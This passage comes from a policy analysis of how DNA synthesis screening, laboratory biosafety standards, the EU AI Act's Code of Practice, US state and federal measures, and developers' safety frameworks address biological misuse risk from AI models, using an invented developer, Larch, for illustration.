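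This history is a reason not to expect a quick standard on AI models. DNA suppliers had common screening protocols for more than a decade, and a test with known answers, before anyone registered a project on detailed international requirements. AI developers have no common protocols or test of that kind for biological misuse.

### Where national rules stand

Governments are moving faster than ISO. The United States now has the most developed rules, although they do not cover the whole market.

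| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and, through them, their suppliers | Issued in November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Businesses that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | Under negotiation, with adoption expected in 2027 |
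| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, though it addresses all users and suppliers in the country | In use; a law is under consideration |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers | Stalled by a dispute over genetic modification |

The White House issued the US policy on 5 November 2026 to replace a 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving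 more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

NIST has to write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers with simulated attacks, whereas suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework. NIST's standards should be in use years before ISO 20688-3 could reach a final vote, and the ISO drafters will probably have to adopt NIST's definitions or explain why theirs differ. But NIST may not have the money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of an article in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who calls the change real progress but says it is uncertain whether funding will arrive for so much work in so little time.

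The policy also does not cover research without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that such work makes up 25 per cent of the research on human pathogens in the United States. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into one law that covers every supplier, whoever its customers are.

The EU's proposal would cover the whole market from the start. Mehta and Hopkins report that member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and that fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, a new advisory group on biosecurity would also monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models used in biology.

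The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is voluntary. Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law requiring customer checks and reports of suspicious activity.

Supporters of a mandate sometimes understate how hard it is to show that it is worth its cost. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compared voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding and mandatory regulation. Zakaria and colleagues conclude from work of this kind in the UK and the EU that screening can pay for itself even after allowing for the concerns of suppliers and researchers. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how likely someone is to cause an outbreak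 with purchased DNA, and there is no record of such outbreaks from which to calculate that likelihood.

### Laboratory accidents and ISO 35001

Screening cannot prevent an accident in which a legitimate customer orders a permitted sequence and then handles it badly, so laboratories also need good biosafety. ISO 35001, published in 2019, is a management system standard for laboratories and other organisations that work with hazardous biological materials. A laboratory that follows it identifies the hazards in its work, assesses the risks, puts controls in place and checks whether they are effective. The same process covers theft and misuse as well as accidental exposure and release. ISO 20688-2 takes its definitions of biosafety and biosecurity from ISO 35001 and suggests it as a basis for DNA makers' biorisk management.

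Like ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, ISO 35001 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. National rules and a laboratory's own risk assessment determine how strictly the laboratory must contain a given organism.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, argues that policy on AI and biology has focused too much on deliberate misuse. Laboratory accidents have also caused well-documented harm, in both weapons programmes and ordinary research. AI lets more people do advanced work, which may increase the number of accidents. AI may also bring in what GovAI calls "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work at the margins of the usual safety rules.

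Some invented numbers show why the last group matters. Suppose 1,000 established laboratories have 2 accidents per 100 laboratories each year, or 20 in total. AI then helps 500 new groups start similar work without biosafety staff, and they have 6 accidents per 100 groups each year, or 30 in total. The number of laboratories has grown by half, but annual accidents have risen from 20 to 50.

GovAI proposes four first steps:

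- Developers should require a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before giving anyone access to the AI models with the most dangerous biological capabilities.
- A central registry should collect reports of accidents and near misses that involve AI.
- Insurers, funders and investors should take biosafety standards into account.
- Self-driving laboratories, in which software and robots run experiments with little human involvement, should have containment standards that include conditions for stopping an experiment.

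Certification to ISO 35001 would connect laboratory standards directly to AI models. A developer that offers managed access has to decide whom to trust, and the certificate could help it decide without inspecting anyone's laboratory. Certification would suit institutions better than individuals, though, and many of the groups GovAI worries about would find it too expensive. They might then use an open model that doesn't require a certificate.

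The claim that AI will increase laboratory accidents is still largely a forecast. GovAI also accepts that most accidents do much less harm than a successful attack could. But the case for the measures it recommends does not depend entirely on the forecast, because training, containment and near-miss reporting would reduce accidents in existing laboratories too. Some would also help against misuse by making it easier to notice people who break the rules. GovAI presents biosafety as the foundation of a layered defence and wants separate measures against deliberate attacks.

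### Gaps in screening

Most of the world's DNA suppliers may not screen orders at all. Zakaria and colleagues report that IBBIS could find public evidence of screening for only 69 of the more than 700 suppliers it knows of. Others may screen without saying so, and the 69 probably account for much more than a tenth of sales, since the largest companies joined a screening consortium years ago. Researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS in interviews that the suppliers they used did little or no screening. Even established suppliers make mistakes. In one red-team study cited by Zakaria and colleagues, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that should have prompted more questions.

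Supporters reply that countries that buy a lot of synthetic DNA can extend screening beyond their borders. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's supply, so a foreign supplier that wants their business would have to meet US rules. Several of China's largest suppliers already screen under the consortium's protocol, although China has no national policy. The pressure is weakest on small suppliers that sell only locally. Zakaria and colleagues recommend that these suppliers start with basic checks and improve gradually, because they might not take part at all if faced with the most advanced requirements.

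Transparency is in some tension with security. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers are careless. A standard with public certificates would help honest buyers choose a supplier, but it would also show attackers which suppliers had none.

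Benchtop machines let users make DNA without ordering it. The 2024 US framework covered the sale of these machines. Under the new policy, the machine must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this requirement applies only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older ones but does not require it, so the requirement will cover all machines in use only once laboratories have retired the older ones.

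AI-designed sequences may be the most lasting problem. The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* explains that most screening systems compare an order with known pathogens and toxins, a method that becomes less reliable when AI can produce a sequence that looks different but works similarly. This weakens the claim that screening works equally well whichever model a customer used.

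Major suppliers have updated their software since studies exposed the weakness, though Zakaria and colleagues report that performance still varies between tools. NIST measured how often AI-designed proteins work, using safe proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and found that a design can have the right predicted structure without keeping the original function. Attackers would therefore have to deal with many failed designs. This protection may shrink, because NIST's later tests of more than 30,000 enzyme variants showed that some design methods do better than others.

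Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents this as a way to give suppliers more confidence in what they ship. A watermark can identify designs from tools that add one, but suppliers can infer little from its absence. Customer checks may be more dependable because they do not require the supplier to recognise the sequence.

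Some routes to a dangerous organism do not involve synthesis. Gronvall notes that scientists have many other ways to alter DNA, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against any pandemic, natural or not.

### Why specialists want model standards as well

Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. Life scientists, critics of AI and the heads of major AI companies backed a June 2026 open letter, republished by HEAL Security, that called on US lawmakers to make it law. The companies' support is welcome, but the law would place little burden on them because DNA suppliers would have to do the screening.

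Few of these supporters want to rely on screening alone. The Belfer Center at Harvard criticises US policy because safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary and screening is not mandatory across the whole private market. In the Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) cover general-purpose models, biological data, design tools, and synthesis and laboratories as separate parts of prevention. Zakaria and colleagues likewise treat screening as one of several imperfect layers. A supplier sees an order only near the end of a project, whereas a model's developer may see requests for help much earlier. Screening also does not address help with steps that need no synthetic DNA.

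Model safeguards and DNA synthesis screening can stop many more attempts together than either can alone. If their failures were independent, safeguards that stopped 80 per cent of attempts and screening that stopped 90 per cent would together let only 2 per cent through. But a team with an unrestricted design tool has no model safeguard to overcome, and its designs may also be harder for a supplier to recognise. Test sets for screening would therefore need to include harmless stand-ins for what the newest design tools can produce, and NIST would need those tools' developers to help keep the sets up to date.

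## The case for legal requirements with standards to fill in the detail

The new US policy on DNA synthesis will bind suppliers that serve federally funded researchers, but the developer of an AI model usually still decides how much biological risk is acceptable. Supporters of legislation object to companies making this decision, however carefully they make it. The people who would fall ill in an outbreak have no say in a developer's risk criteria, and many will never have used its product.

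On this view, a legislature should decide which developers have duties, how much risk they may impose on the public and what happens if they break the rules. Standards bodies should supply the technical detail, such as how to run a test and report the results. Lawmakers lack the expertise to write test methods and cannot amend a statute every time the methods improve.

A developer also bears only a small part of the harm it might cause. Suppose that Larch, the invented developer, is worth $20 billion and would lose $50 million by delaying a release. The release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an outbreak that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $1 billion, or 20 times the cost of the delay. But Larch cannot lose more than the $20 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $2 million, which is less than it would lose by delaying. A voluntary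 standard does not change this calculation, but a law can if it lets a regulator fine Larch for skipping a test even when no one has been harmed yet.

In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", and for mandatory independent audits. Their evidence was mostly a series of incidents with AI agents that summer and accounts from whistleblowers, with little about biology. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) makes a similar demand for biology. He calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis because he thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough.

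### How the EU's AI Act works for general-purpose models

EU product law has divided the work this way since the 1980s. The AI Act applies the same idea to AI, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. For a developer like Larch, the process has four steps.

1. **Classification.** The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Larch must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power but has similar capabilities or impact.
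2. **Duties.** Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation up to date, as Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* explains. Because its model poses systemic risk, Larch must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble includes lower barriers to biological weapons among these risks.
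3. **Evidence of compliance.** Larch can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, meet a harmonised standard if one exists, or show that it fulfils its duties in some other adequate way.
4. **Supervision.** The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can demand documents and test the model. The Commission can order Larch to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

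The three ways of showing compliance differ in who writes the detail and in how much legal protection they give.

| Route | Who writes the detail | Legal effect | Open to Larch now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, after consulting developers and others | Larch can rely on it to show compliance | Yes |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity | No |
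| Its own method | Larch | The Commission assesses whether the method is adequate | Yes |

The Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses to sign it must still meet the same legal duties by other means.

A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. If Larch met a harmonised standard, the authorities would have to show that it had still broken the law. The European Commission describes this benefit as unique to harmonised standards, so signing the Code does not provide it.

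A standard acquires this legal effect in stages. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that identifies the legal requirements to cover. The bodies' experts write the text, while Commission officials attend meetings and point out problems but do not draft. After the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if it is satisfactory, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

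The Commission does not appear to have requested a standard for general-purpose models. It lists ten areas in which it has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and all ten concern AI systems. It says the current work, which includes the draft risk management standard prEN 18228, focuses on high-risk systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices. A developer could one day gain a presumption of conformity for a high-risk product built on its model, but the presumption would not cover its duties for the model itself.

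The Act allows for standards on those duties and directs the Commission to request them where applicable. The Commission could therefore request a standard that covers biological risk without needing new legislation. Until it does, the Code is the most detailed text that connects European law to the biological risks of general-purpose models.

### What the Code requires for biological risk

The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents its safety and security chapter as a set of state-of-the-art practices that providers can rely on to meet their duties for models with systemic risk.

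Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: CBRN harm, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code's definition of CBRN risk includes accidents as well as attacks, so it covers both biosafety and biosecurity. It also covers models that would enable more people to carry out an attack and models that would increase the damage an already capable group could do.

For biology, a signatory has to do the following.

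- It describes how its model could contribute to harm and tests the model with suitable methods, which may include question sets, red teaming and studies of human uplift. Its testers must try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a likely attacker would.
- It defines measurable risk tiers, usually in terms of capabilities, and explains why the risk at each tier is acceptable or not. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do. The signatory also has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that turn out weaker than expected.
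- It adds safeguards that can withstand attack, such as filtering the training data, monitoring use or limiting access to vetted users.
- It brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available.
- It sends the AI Office a report on the model when it puts the model on the EU market. If the risk is unacceptable, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

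The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, shows how a developer could turn such requirements into a policy. It includes a method for deciding when a risk becomes unacceptable, a plan for responding to serious incidents and a list of events that should trigger a new assessment.

The Code still does not prescribe a numerical limit for biological uplift, a baseline or a set of tasks. Larch could set its limit at a gain of 10 percentage points and a competitor could choose 20, as they could under ISO/IEC 23894. But under the Code both companies must explain their choices to a regulator, which can question and compare those choices and ultimately order a model off the market, a power that an auditor certifying a management system does not have.

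Most biological design tools are not subject to these duties. Under the Act, the Commission can consider whether a model takes in or produces biological sequences when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. But the Commission's guidelines use a narrower test for whether a model is general-purpose in the first place. The indicative criterion is that the model was trained using more than 10²³ operations and can generate text, speech, images or video. A genome model may use that much computing power and still fall outside the definition because it generates DNA sequences. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that these guidelines contradict the aims of the Act and the Code.

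The Commission could revise the guidelines more easily than Parliament and the member states could amend the Act. But a wider definition would bring university groups under rules written for large companies, unless the Commission also adapted the duties to smaller developers.

### What GovAI found

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, concludes that the current rules leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risk. It identifies three problems this creates for the AI Office.

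The first concerns comparison, because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Suppose Larch reports success rates of 20 per cent for people with an internet search and 35 per cent for people with its model. A competitor, Rowan, gives its control group an older free model and reports 40 per cent for that group and 56 per cent for people with its new model. Rowan's gain is larger in percentage points (16 against 15), but Larch's is larger as a ratio (1.75 against 1.4). The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. An official who received only each company's preferred figure could not tell which model needed stronger safeguards.

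GovAI also found that providers concentrate on the standard public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to other ways of releasing it, such as trusted access programmes. These give vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, abilities that the developer withholds from the public. If Larch switches off refusals for 500 approved laboratories, tests of its public chat service will no longer show what those users can do. A trial with novices would not show this either, because the users are trained scientists. Larch would need to test the less restricted version with suitable experts and check how easily someone could get access with a false application or a stolen account.

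The third problem is that the AI Office has limited information about how providers monitor biological risk and respond to new findings, both before and after release. A provider may have a sound procedure that nobody outside the company can assess, or one of its teams may find a worrying result and not share it.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and identifies five priorities. The right-hand column below illustrates what each priority could mean for Larch.

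| GovAI's priority | What Larch might do |
|---|---|
| Evaluate trusted access | Test the version without refusals, using trained biologists, before giving it to laboratories |
| Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting | Decide which signs of misuse go to a senior manager, how quickly, and when to inform the AI Office |
| Report how well safeguards work | Give the red team's hours, skills and success rate as well as the types of safeguard |
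| Match capability thresholds to named responses | State in advance that a gain above 10 points means limited access, for example |
| Report uplift in a standard format | Publish both groups' success rates, the baseline, the tasks, the number of people and the uncertainty |

Providers could adopt many of these measures under the existing Code, but GovAI notes that some also depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. A common reporting format is probably the easiest first step, because it does not require agreement on how much uplift is dangerous and would give a standards committee comparable results to work from. However, two companies could still fill in the same form after studies of very different quality.

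The AI Office is also paying for tests of its own. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced that the Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations. SecureBio is part of a consortium led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. GovAI is also a member, so it has a stake in how the Office approaches evaluation. If the Office ran the same evaluations on every provider's model, it could compare the models without waiting for the companies to agree on a method. SecureBio already had a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI, NIST's AI centre, which might make it easier for the Office and CAISI to compare findings.

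### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name a standard or require a developer to meet one.

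SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One of the listed causes is expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. But each developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds for judging whether a model could create such a risk. If a developer breaks its published framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

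A new standard could make SB 53 stricter without an amendment. If the INCITS committee finishes its project on frontier AI risks, developers will have to explain how their frameworks incorporate the standard, and a company that ignored it would have to say so openly. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing the law to influence AI governance across the country and abroad.

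New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Like California's law, it relies on a safety document that the developer writes. The version passed in June required developers to review this document every year against "industry best practices". That phrase is an even looser reference to standards than California's, and a developer could argue that a practice was not yet common enough to count.

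### The federal access framework

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), officials shared its main points with a few technology companies. ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a public call to release it, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework includes a biological test or what result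 would cause officials to object. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an analysis of the order, warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs out of faith in institutions instead of on verifiable evidence.

The government has also intervened without using the framework. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026, calls the overall result a licensing system in practice. LawAI, a legal research organisation, objects that officials had to improvise with powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that Anthropic received no due process, though it takes no position on whether the controls were wise. It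 wants Congress to replace such measures with legislation.

This episode also strengthens the case for law from the developers' side. A company that knows the test and the limit in advance can prepare for them and can appeal if officials apply them wrongly.

### Hazard levels and mandatory testing

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would give the government control of the scale developers now use to grade their own models. The document does not name the politician or organisation behind it, so its political support is hard to judge.

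Under this proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and publish both within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. As bank examiners do in large financial institutions, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. They would check whether each model's safeguards matched its hazard level while the company was still building it.

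The proposal is modeled on two existing systems, the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets for laboratories. Each of the four biosafety levels combines equipment, building design and working practices. A laboratory chooses its level mainly based on which organism it handles, how the organism spreads, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists.

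The comparison works well as an argument for a common scale, which would let examiners, developers and buyers use the same terms, just as laboratories use set precautions instead of negotiating new ones for every experiment. But a laboratory normally knows which organism it has, whereas a developer has to infer a model's abilities from tests that experts dispute. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can contain it as a laboratory contains an organism behind doors and filters. An examiner would therefore have to assign an open-weight model's level before release and assume that users will remove the safeguards.

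The CDC's biosafety levels are also less binding than the proposal might suggest. They appear in a guidance manual and become mandatory mainly through funding conditions and the regulations on particularly dangerous pathogens. A hazard scale for AI could start as published guidance too, and Congress could make it mandatory after examiners had used it for a few years.

Six months looks optimistic for agreeing on the biological levels. NIST never finished AI 800-1, even though it left out numerical thresholds.

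Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also calls for compulsory government testing of models "at the true frontier" before release, because such models may have new abilities and governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Other models would undergo a mix of internal tests, independent assessment and government scrutiny that increased with risk. Governments would set the safety standards, building on industry practice but keeping control over requirements and important decisions.

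Support from a developer as large as Microsoft makes mandatory testing harder to dismiss as a demand from people who dislike AI. But Microsoft's focus on frontier-defining models fits biology poorly. A model released a year after a frontier model may cross the same biological threshold without being new or especially capable overall, and its developer may publish the weights. A law would do better to base compulsory biological testing on what a model can do than on whether it leads the field.

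*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills Congress could pass: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before every release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

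Sponsors from both parties announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The first defined term in an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The general ISO standards let each organisation decide what level is acceptable.

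Hashim and colleagues also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors will need criteria for biological misuse, which no US standard provides yet.

### China's standards committee

China ties standards to law more closely than the United States does. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must follow interim rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued in 2023, and many must register with the government before launch. In 2024, Technical Committee 260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published a document that sets out a test for their models. Testers take at least 1,000 questions from a bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also decline at least 95 per cent of the questions taken from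 a separate bank of questions it ought to decline. The document became the basis of a national standard in 2025. Its risk categories mainly concern banned political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights, so the test does little to measure the risk of biological misuse. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 warns that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and obtain biological weapons, but it is guidance and sets no biological threshold. China therefore has the legal means to require a numerical biosecurity test but has not published one.

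### Objections and replies

Critics worry about writing immature science into law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in a proposed federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. The institute expects building them to take several years and notes that the proposal covers this work in single sentences.

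Numbers in a statute are especially likely to become outdated. A computing threshold may miss dangerous models as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power. A test written into a statute would be harder to correct than one in a technical specification, and developers might train their models to pass it.

Supporters reply that legislatures can set the duty and leave the method to someone who can update it. The EU did this when it required evaluations in the AI Act, described them in a Code of Practice and then hired specialists to build biological tests. Lawmakers can also start with requirements that developers already know how to meet, such as keeping records, reporting incidents and giving a regulator access. A numerical limit on uplift could follow once several laboratories get similar results from the same test.

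The reply is convincing for duties to test and report, but less so for a rule that decides which models may be sold. The presumption of conformity is also a weak point. If the Commission cited a poor biological standard in the Official Journal, every developer that met it would gain legal protection, and the authorities would have to prove that a model was unsafe despite meeting the standard. The Code's weaker legal effect is an advantage when a test is still changing.

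Different countries may also impose conflicting rules. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. He was responding to six principles that Senator Maria Cantwell set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Londono wants one federal law that overrides state laws. ARI and its allies want a federal minimum that states can exceed, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would override stronger state laws.

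Deadlines for reporting incidents differ between jurisdictions. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York gives 72 hours. The EU's Code sets deadlines from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A developer can handle these differences by always meeting the earliest deadline, but running separate biological trials for each jurisdiction would be much more expensive.

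A shared test method would avoid most of that expense without requiring every country to accept the same risk. In its final trial, Larch could rule out a gain of more than 7.6 percentage points. It could send that result to three governments with limits of 5, 8 and 10 points, and it would meet every limit except the 5-point one. Microsoft similarly proposes compatible test specifications, evidence standards and qualifications for evaluators, so that governments can recognise each other's assessments.

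International standards could provide this common method, but only if they fit the law. The European Commission prefers to use them where possible, and an agreement between CEN and ISO lets Europe adopt an ISO text in full. But the Commission asked for a new European standard on quality management because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match those of the AI Act. A biological test method might be easier to adopt across jurisdictions than a management standard, because it can describe how to measure uplift without defining anyone's legal duties.

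Critics also complain that a law backed by standards makes people's obligations depend on texts that private organisations write and sell. Citizens can read the AI Act for free but usually have to buy the standards that explain how to comply with it. A small laboratory or a patients' group may not be able to afford them all.

Courts have begun to address public access to standards. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the toy safety standards at issue. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that a non-profit could post standards that governments had incorporated into law. Neither ruling makes every standard free. Governments can avoid the problem by relying on public documents, such as NIST's guidelines and the EU's Code, or by paying standards bodies to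 publish the relevant texts.

Free access would not settle who decides how much risk is acceptable. European law has so far avoided that decision, and both prEN 18228 and the Code leave it to the provider. A regulator can reject a bad decision, which is an improvement on self-regulation. A legislature that wanted to decide for itself could state the limit in terms of harm, as California did when it defined a catastrophe, and ask a technical body to propose the corresponding test result.

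## The case for voluntary commitments, and how far they have been kept

Defenders of voluntary commitments point out that somebody must develop good practice before a law or a standard can describe it. A committee can agree on a method only after several organisations have tried one and compared results. In DNA synthesis, for example, the largest suppliers adopted a common screening protocol in 2009, 15 years before ISO published its standard.

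Developers also have most of the relevant knowledge. They can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, and they can see what users ask it to do. Panjabi describes a 2026 disclosure in which Anthropic reported five cases of biological misuse of its models and banned the accounts. A standards committee learns of such cases only if a company shares them.

Companies can also correct a commitment quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, whereas ISO reviews a standard every five years. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. A company can work with such gaps and fill them as it learns, but an auditor could do little with a standard that had them.

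### From the Seoul promises to a US standards project

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted. The signatories included the largest American developers, companies from Europe and the Middle East, and Zhipu.ai from China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

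The signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and explain how their safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds. As Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

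The companies set their own thresholds under this arrangement, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared ones, including for AI help with building biological weapons. That work lost momentum at the Paris summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes companies presenting their frameworks in hotels around the city, away from the official programme.

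The Frontier Model Forum did more to bring the frameworks together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its *Publications* list includes several works on biology: a classification of safety tests (December 2024), tiers for reporting their results (March 2025), the paper on thresholds (May 2025) and a classification of safeguards (July 2025). In March 2025, the Forum also announced an agreement on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities.

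The INCITS project on frontier AI risk began in June 2026, two years after the Seoul promises, with the endorsement of the Forum's executive director. The committee can start with shared terms and several published policies to compare, which SC 42 did not have when it wrote its general guidance. But the Forum mostly recorded what its members were already doing, so the committee will still have to settle the baseline and decide how much uplift is significant.

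### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has two biological thresholds, one for known weapons and one for new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in 2025, makes a similar distinction between "High" and "Critical" capability. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to meet legal requirements, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

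| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | The model gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat |
| What the company must then do | Keep up protections at least as strong as its current ones | Hold the model back until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
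| Upper threshold | The model can replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon without recruiting one | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human intervention |
| What the company must then do | Extend its protections to more uses, and identify the most worrying routes to harm and share them with policymakers | Add safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model |

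Anthropic defines the upper threshold more precisely than OpenAI. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and an expert who is one of only a few hundred. The harm would be at least comparable to COVID-19, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An evaluator could design a study around that description. Both policies are vaguer about the lower threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's lower threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

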